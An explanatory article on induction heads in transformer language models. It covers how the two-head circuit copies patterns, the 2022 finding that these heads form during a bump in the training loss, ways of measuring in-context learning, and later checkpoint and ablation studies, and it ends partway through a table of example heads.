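# Induction heads, the bump in the training loss and theories of in-context learning

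## Induction heads, loss curves and the two meanings of in-context learning

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues patterns already present in the text. If a story has introduced "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Dursley", more likely to come next. Induction heads are among the many attention heads in a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. Attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another.

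Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named induction heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found them in very small models and explained how they work. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads form in the same short stretch of training in which a model learns to use its context and its loss curve shows a bump. They proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning here means improvement in a model's predictions that comes from its input text, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and later researchers have tested the proposal and tried to explain it mathematically.

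### Tokens, loss and the training curve

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary had roughly 50,000 entries in the models Elhage and colleagues studied. How a word is split can depend on whether a space precedes it. "Ralph" with a space in front is usually one token, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space, it can become "R" and "alph". At every position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

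The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, 3.0 if it was 5%, and 10.8 if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. For example, a loss 0.4 nats lower means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.

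Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss over a very large body of text. The training loss curve plots that average against the amount of text processed so far, and it typically falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Because the curve averages over thousands of tokens at a time, a new skill that matters for only a few of them leaves no visible mark, so Olsson and colleagues took a visible bump to signal a widespread change in behaviour. By "bump" they mean a short stretch in which the loss falls visibly faster than it did before or does afterwards, not a rise in the loss.

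### What an attention head computes

Each position in a transformer has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Different layers can also write in different directions of the vector space, so one position can hold several facts at once, such as the current token and the one before it.

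Most layers of a standard transformer are either feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which work on each position separately, or attention layers, which move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, 12 in a typical small model of 2021. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then combines the query at the current position with the key at the same or an earlier position to get a score, which is large when the two point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

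Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head's computation splits into two independent parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads from (they call this the QK circuit), and the value and output matrices determine how what it reads affects the prediction (the OV circuit). An induction head needs a particular structure in each circuit.

### The induction circuit on a short sequence

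In the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C, because C followed B the first time. The induction circuit predicts C using two heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. Position 3 then holds the token C and a record that the previous token was B. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B forms its query from that token, and its keys come from these records rather than from the tokens at those positions. The query for B therefore matches the key at position 3, and the head reads the C there and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output. In Q-composition and V-composition, the later head builds its queries and values, respectively,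 in this way.

Softmax determines how much of the head's attention goes to C. If a match scores 1 and the other four positions score 0, C receives e¹/(e¹ + 4) of the attention, or about 0.40. If the match scores 4, C receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or about 0.93.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match with the query B | Weight if a match scores 1 | Weight if a match scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
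| 1 | A | none | no | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | A | no | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 3 | C | B | yes | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 4 | A | C | no | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 5 | B | A | no | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With the weak score, the head copies a mixture in which A and B together outweigh C. Longer texts need higher scores, so a partial match is of little use in them. In a context of 500 positions, a score of 4 gives the matching token a weight of only about 0.10, and the score has to be about 8.4 for the weight to reach 0.9.

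When the current token had not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed nothing. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A, B and C are. It needs no stored table of word pairs, so it works on sequences that never appeared in the training text.

### Why a single layer falls short

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. In a one-layer model, a head's score for a position therefore depends only on the current token, the token at that position and the positions of the two. In A B C A B, a head at the final B can give C some weight because C tends to follow B in general. It would give C the same score in X Y C A B, where C doesn't follow B.

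One-layer models rely on a cruder mechanism. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model without MLPs amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. For example, one rule can link "keep … in" to "mind" and another can link "keep … at" to "bay". But because a head determines where it attends separately from what it outputs, a head that implements both rules must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In the one-layer model they analysed, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of tokens seen earlier in places where general statistics made those tokens plausible. This copying is a primitive form of in-context learning.

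*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that suffices for the task. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange when each holds part of the input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the consequence that, for sequences of length N, no single layer can compute the task if its size grows more slowly than N. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) reports from work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that the exact quantity is the number of heads times the dimension times the numerical precision, and that this product must grow at least in proportion to N.

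These theorems describe growth and don't specify the constants. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions at 32 bits multiply to about 24,600, well above the 2,048 tokens that the small models of 2021 could read at once. The theorems alone therefore don't explain why one-layer models of that size lack induction heads. The simpler argument about parallel heads does, and it fits the training results, since neither Anthropic paper found any induction heads in ordinary one-layer models.

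### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied two-layer models with attention heads but no MLPs. Without MLPs, and with the attention weights held fixed, the model's output is a sum over paths from input tokens to output logits, and each path can be studied by multiplying the matrices along it. For every pair of heads in different layers, they measured how strongly the later head reads from the directions in which the earlier one writes. They calculated this as the size of the product of the two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the separate matrices, minus the value expected from random matrices. Most pairs had no substantial link. The main exception was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads.

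They then found that, in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where "Dursley" and "Potters" recur, those second-layer heads often attended to an earlier occurrence of the token that was about to come next. One familiar paragraph is weak evidence, so they also tried a harder test, a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics of language don't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places.

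Finally, Elhage and colleagues checked the weights themselves. In their notation, the part of the attention score that matters is Id ⊗ A₋₁ ⊗ W. The first factor leaves the query where it is, the second uses the previous-token head to move key information one place along, and the matrix W compares the two tokens. If the account is right, W should favour pairs of identical tokens, and the matrix that leads from the token read to the logits should raise that same token. They tested both predictions through eigenvalues. An eigenvector of such a matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple, so positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens favour themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly skewed towards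 positive.

They had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, but that did not make the test circular. A large product of matrices can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the positive sign was a real prediction. They were more cautious about the statistic itself, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

Because of a software bug in the original analysis, the diagram of links between heads measured a narrower quantity than intended, one that induction heads respond to especially strongly. The corrected version leaves the role of the previous-token head unchanged. It also shows that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. This fits with those two heads matching on more than one token of history.

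In an outside replication, published as a comment with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the real attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, or to the first token if there was no earlier copy, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore accounts for about two thirds of the induction heads' effect on the loss, and the fuller rule leaves about a quarter unexplained.

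The fifth of the six arguments in the 2022 paper rests on this reverse-engineering. A head that looks up precedents in the context works like a nearest-neighbour method, which improves with more examples, so it must make later tokens easier to predict than earlier ones. The two-layer models also had no other likely source of this gain, since plain copying heads also exist in one-layer models, which show little of it. Olsson and colleagues rated the argument as strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models and medium evidence that they do in large ones. They rated it as weak evidence that the heads contribute the majority of in-context learning in small attention-only models, and did not use it to support that claim for other models. They could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, and they only hypothesized that heads in large models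 might use the same mechanism to match similar meanings instead of identical tokens.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism besides the previous-token route in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. This one uses positions. On A B C A B, an earlier head at the final B attends to the first B and copies its position, 2, into the current residual stream. The later head shifts that number forward by one and attends to position 3. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head shapes the later head's query. The mechanism needs information about position in the residual stream, which GPT-2 provides, whereas Anthropic's models supplied position only to the queries and keys.

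### Scores that identify an induction head

Multiplying out weights was impractical in large models, so in 2022 Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, using two scores. For the prefix-matching score, they generated a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated it four times and put a start token in front. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats. A head that attends only to those tokens scores close to 1. The sequence is random because, in ordinary text, a head could find the right token just by attending to words that plausibly come next.

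On a random sequence, the copying score compares how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token it attends to with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sample. The ratio is rescaled to run from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to 1 (it raises only the attended token). An induction head must both match prefixes and copy. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, which they did not count as induction heads. Copying scores vary widely even among accepted induction heads. Three that they picked out in a 13-billion-parameter model had prefix-matching scores between 0.75 and 0.94 and copying scores between 0.20 and 0.89.

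In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the measures taken from the weights. In a large model, a high score shows what a head does but not whether it works through the previous-token route or the positional one. Not every paper uses the same score. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on pairs of items and labels followed by one of the items again, as in A 0 B 1 A. They measured "induction strength" as the attention from the last A to the label 0 minus the attention from the last A to the label 1, so a head that attends equally to both labels has an induction strength of zero.

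### Two meanings of in-context learning

The scores describe heads. In-context learning is a property of the whole model, and researchers measure it in two ways that can disagree.

The older approach, which Olsson and colleagues trace to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, is to put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and see whether the model solves a new case. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers on such prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) used tasks of this kind, such as turning singular nouns into plurals and naming a country's capital. The other approach uses no tasks and measures how much easier prediction becomes as the text goes on. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, so a larger value means more gain from context. (Olsson and colleagues often subtract in the opposite order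 in their 2022 paper, which makes their scores negative.) They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but report that other choices did not change their conclusions. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token text, and the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as two invented examples show. The first model has learned only literal copying. Names and set phrases recur in a long contract or novel, so its loss might drop from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. But if the prompt is "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru", the model has nothing to copy, because "Peru" has not appeared earlier and "Lima" does not appear at all. Its few-shot accuracy on this task is close to zero. The second model grasps the country–capital pattern from two examples and answers correctly every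 time. Suppose that on ordinary text it has extracted everything useful by the 50th token. Its token-loss difference is then zero, although its few-shot accuracy is perfect. Many few-shot prompts end before the 50th token, where the token-loss difference does not reward good predictions.

Real models lie between these extremes, but the two measures diverge in them too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measured both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference, the latter over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public training dataset. It traced few-shot accuracy mainly to function vector heads rather than induction heads. A function vector head's output carries a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate.

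The examples in the Peru prompt indicate the task, but the model has to get the fact that Lima is Peru's capital from its weights. Using associations stored in the weights during training, such as the expectation that "Obama" follows "Barack", is called in-weights learning. Many few-shot tasks combine in-context and in-weights learning, and Olsson and colleagues note a dispute over whether a model given examples learns something new or merely locates an ability it already had. Singh and colleagues removed this ambiguity by reassigning the labels at random in every training sequence, so that storing a fixed link between item and label was no use and the model could get the answer only from the context.

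### What "phase change" meant in 2022

Olsson and colleagues called the short stretch of training in which these things happen together "the phase change". They meant an abrupt change in the model's behaviour, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting", that shows at the same time in the overall loss and in-context learning curves and in the appearance of particular heads. They defined the start and end of the stretch by how fast the in-context learning score was changing. They considered "grokking", in which a network trained on a small task jumps late in training from chance performance to complete generalisation, the most similar known effect in machine learning.

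Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly, for a point at which a system's free energy stops being a smooth function of a quantity such as temperature. A true break of this kind occurs only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and a finite model's loss curve can be very steep without containing one. The horizontal axis also differs, since melting happens as the temperature changes, while a training curve follows a model through time. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) does not claim to have found a phase transition in the physicists' sense, and its term "phase change" is best read as describing how fast the change happens.

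## What was seen in the training curves of language models

Olsson and colleagues based the term "phase change" on measurements of 34 transformers. They saved snapshots of each model during training and took the same measurements on every snapshot. Twelve of the models were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had no MLPs. Six were full-scale models that Anthropic also used in other projects, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models trained on a different dataset or built with a modified architecture, and their controls.

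The small models were trained on about 10 billion tokens over 10,000 steps, with 200 snapshots of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, at step numbers that mostly double from one to the next. The small models' snapshots are frequent enough to show whether a change was sudden, but the full-scale models' often aren't, because a jump between two snapshots looks the same as a steady rise.

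### Four changes in one stretch of training

At first the models made little use of a long context. Their loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50, so on a geometric average they gave the correct token at most about 1.2 times as much probability at the later position. Within a narrow window early in training, this difference rose to about 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.5, and stayed there until training ended. More than three quarters of the final difference arose in that window.

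Olsson and colleagues also plotted how much the loss falls for each proportional increase in the length of the context. Before the window, the loss largely stops improving at around the 50th token, but after the window it continues to improve past that point.

The token-loss difference rises in this window by definition, so the evidence comes from three other measurements that changed there. Attention heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared abruptly, the training loss showed its bump, and the pattern of which tokens a model predicted well, as distinct from its average loss, changed direction.

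Unlike other irregularities in the loss curves, the bump is where the loss of the deeper small models first diverges from that of the one-layer model. One-layer models show none of the four changes. Olsson and colleagues call the bump the only place in training where the loss curve is not convex, meaning that it gets steeper instead of flatter, but this is too strong if taken strictly. The six-layer model with MLPs also has a loss spike that they could not explain, and a scheduled cut in weight decay (a penalty on large weights) leaves a slight mark at the same step in the curves of all the small models.

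The ranking of small and large models by how fast their loss is falling also reverses at the phase change. Olsson and colleagues are inconsistent about which group's loss falls faster beforehand, so the reversal is the only firm part of this finding.

### Following tokens one by one

To find out which tokens a model had learned to predict, Olsson and colleagues picked one token at random from each of 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded every snapshot's loss on those 10,000 tokens. Each snapshot's losses can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Two models that make the same predictions are at the same point, even if their weights differ.

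Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points vary most. Plotting the points along the top two directions shows the path each model takes during training. The plot leaves out movement in all other directions, so it shows only the broad outline of each path.

The direction of a path depends on which tokens the model is getting better at predicting. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token completes a common word pair and another repeats an unusual name from earlier in the text. If training lowers the loss on the first from 5 nats to 3 while the loss on the second stays at 6, the path runs along one axis. If the loss on the second then drops from 6 to 2 while the first hardly changes, the path turns through a right angle. The paths of all the models with more than one layer turned abruptly in the window where the token-loss difference rose, which means the models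 had begun improving on different tokens.

To see what the model was getting better at, Olsson and colleagues compared the probability it gave each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were at tokens that appear several times in the passage. The name "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and the loss on the last one, "leys", dropped sharply during the window because the model could now complete the name from an earlier occurrence.

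Other predictions got worse. In the paragraph, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the phase change, the model predicted "D", the first token of "Dursley", and its loss on "Potter" went up. This error is more informative than the improvement on "leys", which better grammar or a larger store of facts could also have produced. Neither would explain the higher loss on "Potter", but a rule that copies whatever followed the same word last time would.

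The researchers acknowledge the example's limits by calling the passage a single piece of "anecdata". They also write that the changes are what one would expect if induction heads contributed the majority of in-context learning, but one would also expect the same changes if the heads contributed a third of it. The passage shows that the models began to copy, but not how much of the 0.4 nats comes from copying.

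### Two dates for the window

Olsson and colleagues date the window in two ways. In their main argument, which covers models of all sizes, it runs from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and they estimate that this is 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. In their description of the small models, the phase change appears at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens. (In some copies of the web article by Olsson and colleagues, a lost dash turns this into "13 billion", which is more than the small models ever read.)

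For the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens is the better figure for the phase change. It comes from the description of those models specifically, for which snapshots were frequent. It is also the only figure consistent with the researchers' account of weight decay. They cut weight decay at about 5 billion tokens and dismiss it as a cause because the cut came well after the phase change. If the phase change had lasted until 5 billion tokens in these models, the cut would have come just as it ended.

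The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is rough for the full-scale models because at most one snapshot falls inside it. Their early training steps covered about a million tokens each, so the doubling schedule puts one snapshot at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, or somewhat later in the two largest models. A change at 2.5 billion tokens would show up only as a difference between those two snapshots, so the two dates could describe the same event measured at different resolutions.

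### Reasons to doubt the causal reading

The natural explanation is that induction heads carry out in-context learning, so their formation drives the other changes. Olsson and colleagues support this by arguing that two sharp transitions are very unlikely to coincide by chance across so many models. That is reasonable, but the 34 models are not 34 independent trials. The researchers trained each model once, and all the models that shared a dataset read the same tokens in the same order. An unusual stretch of text, or a scheduled change in the training settings, could have affected many of them at the same moment.

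Learning-rate warm-up, the usual practice of starting training with small weight updates and gradually increasing their size, is a possible cause of the bump. In the small models, warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it ended inside the window of 1 to 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues write that the window does not seem to match any scheduled change, although they also list warm-up as the one change that overlaps with it.

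The one-layer models followed the same schedule on the same text and showed no bump, so neither the warm-up nor the order of the data is enough to produce the change. Either could still influence when the change happens in models capable of it, and could make it happen at similar times across models. Retraining the small models on a dataset of internet books gave the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

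A shared cause is harder to exclude. An induction head works only if a later layer can read what an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. During the window, a model may be learning a general ability to combine layers. Induction heads would then appear together with other mechanisms that depend on that ability, and those mechanisms could account for part of the gain from context. Results from one-layer models don't rule this out, because a single attention layer allows neither induction heads nor any other combination of heads across layers. The concern grows with model size, since large models have more heads and can form combinations that small models can't. Olsson and colleagues regard this as the most compelling alternative to their account of large models.

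The sparse snapshots add to the problem in large models because, as the researchers point out, a coincidence among 15 points in time is less surprising than one among 200. They rated the whole argument as medium, correlational evidence for models of every size, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. The rating for the second claim looks generous, since we can't tell how much of one event is due to another just because they happen together.

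### The same score for every model

Just after the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, and it is about the same at the end of training. Almost everything else about language models improves with size and training, so Olsson and colleagues list this among the results they could not fully explain.

The differences between models stayed slight under other definitions of in-context learning, which used the last token of an 8,192-token context instead of the 500th or varied the earlier position. On some definitions the small models came out slightly ahead.

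Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but most of the gap opens within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, the loss falls by about the same amount for both. A large model may have learned enough about the world to identify the kind of text from a few words, whereas a small model needs more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, and a large model's from 2.4 to 2.0. The small model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 3.3% to 5.0%, and the large model's from 9.1% to 13.5%. Both have an in-context learning score of 0.4, but the large model's loss fell by 17% and the small model's by 12%. The large model had also already learned the easy predictions, so its 0.4 nats were probably harder to gain.

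This makes the constant less surprising, but the large model must still be better at using context by just enough to offset the greater difficulty of what is left to predict, and Olsson and colleagues found no reason why the two should balance so closely. They suggest that the information a model gets from context may instead overlap little with what it learns in other ways. In that case the remaining gains from context would not become harder as the model improves.

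The puzzle weakens the causal argument for the finished model. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so keeping the loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower may require new mechanisms, which wouldn't show up in the score. Induction heads could account for most in-context learning at the phase change and much less of it at the end of training, even though the score stays the same. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the finished model.

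### Checkpoints of other models

Since 2022 other researchers have looked for induction heads in models whose developers publish checkpoints saved during training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) approaches the subject through research on reading. A language model's probabilities can be used to predict how long people take to read each word, and these predictions improve early in training but then stall or get worse. Earlier work had put this turning point at around 2 billion tokens for every size of Pythia, a family of open models released with many checkpoints. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the number was a coincidence and that the turning point was tied to the formation of specialised attention heads.

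They dated the heads' appearance to the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passed a threshold. In the Pythia models, the heads appeared at about 2 billion tokens, in line with the 2022 window for small models. In small GPT-2-type models that they trained themselves, the heads appeared at about 64 million tokens. The date shifted with batch size, the number of text sequences a model reads before each weight update. In three of the four collections of reading data, the turning point shifted with it.

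Aoyama and Wilcox also found that a jump in the prefix-matching score was followed by an improvement in the in-context learning score. The coincidence that Anthropic reported thus appears in models from other developers. But they dated the change using attention patterns, not the loss curve, so their timings don't show whether the loss had a bump at the same time.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) compared models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that model size did not affect when induction heads form. They could predict the timing using only batch size and context length. They repeated six of their training configurations with three random seeds each, and the timing barely changed. That partly answers the worry about single training runs, at least for timing. Their main text reports no bump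 in the training loss.

These results affect the interpretation of the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens reported in 2022. Anthropic's small and full-scale models had the same context length and, early in training, read about the same number of tokens per update. If those two settings determine when the change happens, models of very different sizes should change at about the same time, as they did. The agreement across sizes would then come from their shared training settings, and the window would not apply to transformers in general.

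In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied eight to ten training checkpoints from each of three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, and the other two on a newer dataset called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu gave the models random sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appears once and A returns later, and measured how much attention each head gave to B from the second A. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if attention were spread evenly over all positions.

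By this test the set of induction heads reached its final size, three to six heads, at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The checkpoints are too sparse to measure the apparently large difference between the two datasets. In Pythia the change came between Xu's checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, which fits the 2 billion that Aoyama and Wilcox found. In OLMo it came between 10 and 23 billion. For OLMoE, the earliest checkpoint that the developers published is the one at 20 billion, so the heads may have formed well before it.

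Xu's figures also conflict. In one table, a third of Pythia's final induction heads pass the test at 0.5 billion tokens and a third of OLMo's at 2 billion. Elsewhere, Xu reports that the first heads pass at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo.

| Study | Models | When induction heads appear (training tokens) | Bump in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models, two to six layers | About 1–3 billion | Reported |
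| Olsson and colleagues | Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | Roughly 2.5–5 billion | Reported |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia | About 2 billion | Not used for dating |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Small GPT-2 models | About 64 million, depending on batch size | Not used for dating |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | Between 1.1 and 6.3 billion | None reported |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | Final number of heads between 10 and 23 billion | None reported |
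| Xu | OLMoE | At or before 20 billion | None reported |

Xu gives no loss curves for the three models. The later studies therefore give much stronger evidence that induction heads appear abruptly early in training than that the loss has a visible bump, which none of them was designed to look for.

### Attention sinks and changing heads

Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text whatever the text contains. Induction heads do something similar, but only when they have nothing to match. By the end of training, sinks made up 58% of the heads in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE, though none ever formed in the first two layers of any of these models.

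In OLMo the share of sink heads rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. In Pythia and OLMoE it rose gradually. Half of all heads were sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and by 419 billion in OLMoE, respectively about 11 and 21 times as many tokens as the induction heads took to appear. Xu concludes that induction heads and attention sinks arise in two separate transitions.

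The size of the gap depends on the threshold for counting sinks as established. If the threshold is 10% of heads, sinks arrive in OLMoE at 41 billion tokens, only about twice as late as the induction heads. In Pythia, sinks reach 10% at the same checkpoint where the induction heads arrive, so the order is unknown. OLMo is the clearest case because it had no sink heads at the checkpoint where its induction heads reached their final number. In that model at least, attention sinks can't be the hidden common cause that made induction heads appear.

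The number of induction heads settled early, but which heads they were kept changing, and this bears on the constant-score puzzle. In each model, of all the heads that were either among the first to pass the test or present at the end, only about a third were in both groups. OLMoE's two strongest early heads at first gave B 165 and 156 times the attention of an even spread, but by the end of training they gave it only 3 times and 1 times, and other heads had taken up the pattern. A model can thus keep the same ability, and perhaps the same score, while the parts that produce it change. Since each of the three models is a single training run, which heads change is probably a matter of chance, but the turnover happened in all three.

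### What timing can establish

If in-context learning had improved long before any induction heads existed, the heads could not have caused the improvement. The order that researchers found is compatible with the heads having caused it. Besides the delay that Aoyama and Wilcox saw, Aoyama and colleagues found that models began to predict the correct next token in repeated random sequences slightly after their heads started attending to the right position.

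Timing can also separate events that people have lumped together, as with induction heads and attention sinks in OLMo. A single model in which two changes happen far apart shows that they don't have to happen together. But even if they coincide in many models, one may not cause the other, because a third change could be producing both. How finely events can be separated depends on how closely spaced the checkpoints are and on what is measured. Some researchers date stages of training with the local learning coefficient, which measures the shape of the loss around the current weights and can detect changes that a loss curve doesn't show.

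Aoyama and Wilcox found that language models fit human reading times best when specialised heads form, across training lengths that differ a thousandfold. To test whether the new heads cause the later decline in fit, they switched off heads one at a time, with mixed results. They concluded that the decline comes from how the model goes on learning after the heads have formed. The close match in timing was therefore a good guide to which stage of training mattered, but not to which parts of the model were responsible.

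The guess is that induction heads produce the gain from context, but the fact that both appear at the same stage of training does not show that one causes the other. Testing this requires an intervention. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained small models, and they altered the architecture so that even a single layer could form induction heads, to see whether in-context learning would follow.

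## Examining and removing heads in trained models

Researchers can test whether a model depends on an attention head by switching the head off or replacing its output with an average (ablation) and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models. Each time, they removed one head from one training snapshot and measured the loss again on 10,000 texts, which let them track how much each head mattered throughout training.

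### Single heads in small models

Removing a head affects later heads in two ways. They lose information from the missing head that they would have passed on, and they may attend to different positions, because they build their queries and keys partly from what that head wrote. The main 2022 results come from a "pattern-preserving" ablation, in which Olsson and colleagues deleted the head's output but kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they were in the intact model. This leaves only the first effect.

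Whether attention patterns are kept fixed when a head is removed matters for the induction circuit. A previous-token head helps an induction head only by supplying its keys, which determine where it attends. If the patterns stay fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token without the previous-token head. The effect of losing the circuit therefore appears only when the induction head is removed, although the circuit needs both heads.

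In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. At least for these models, this helps answer the concern that the score might stay at 0.4 nats while the mechanism behind it changes.

Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger, which would normally suggest that the model was using context better. Olsson and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, and that removing a head raises these to 3.8 and 3.2. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6 because a long context makes up for part of the damage.

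A second test doesn't depend on this measure. For each model, the researchers recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change and how it changed when they removed a head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes pointed in opposite directions, so removing the head partly undid the phase change. There is no reason to expect general damage to reverse those particular changes, so this result is more specific than a fall in one score.

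The evidence is weaker for small models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the gain from context is essentially a sum of contributions from individual heads. With MLPs, it can also come from attention layers and MLPs working together, so the effect of removing a head is a poorer guide to its importance. Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance, because if two heads do the same job, removing only one may have little effect. Olsson and colleagues rated the ablations as strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in both kinds of small model. They rated the evidence that induction heads contribute most of it as strong in attention-only models and medium in models with MLPs.

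"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) includes no ablations of its full-scale models, so its claim about large models had no ablation evidence when it was published. The ablations would have taken too much compute. Measuring the loss takes more compute as the number of parameters grows, and larger models also have more heads to remove. The 13-million-parameter model has 32 heads and the 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600, so a full set of ablations on one snapshot would take roughly 50,000 times as much compute for the larger model.

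In Redwood Research's replication, which also used only two-layer attention-only models, a simple induction pattern accounted for about two thirds of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adam Scherlis noticed in that work that the heads also matched some tokens with similar meanings, so their copying was not purely literal. Olsson and colleagues relied on this kind of looser matching in their argument about large models.

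### Induction heads that translate and classify

For large models, Olsson and colleagues studied individual examples. In their 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and examined what else those heads did.

| Head | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
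| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word that should come next, in another language |
| Pattern matching | 8 (the article's running text gives 26) | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to the labels of earlier examples in the same category |

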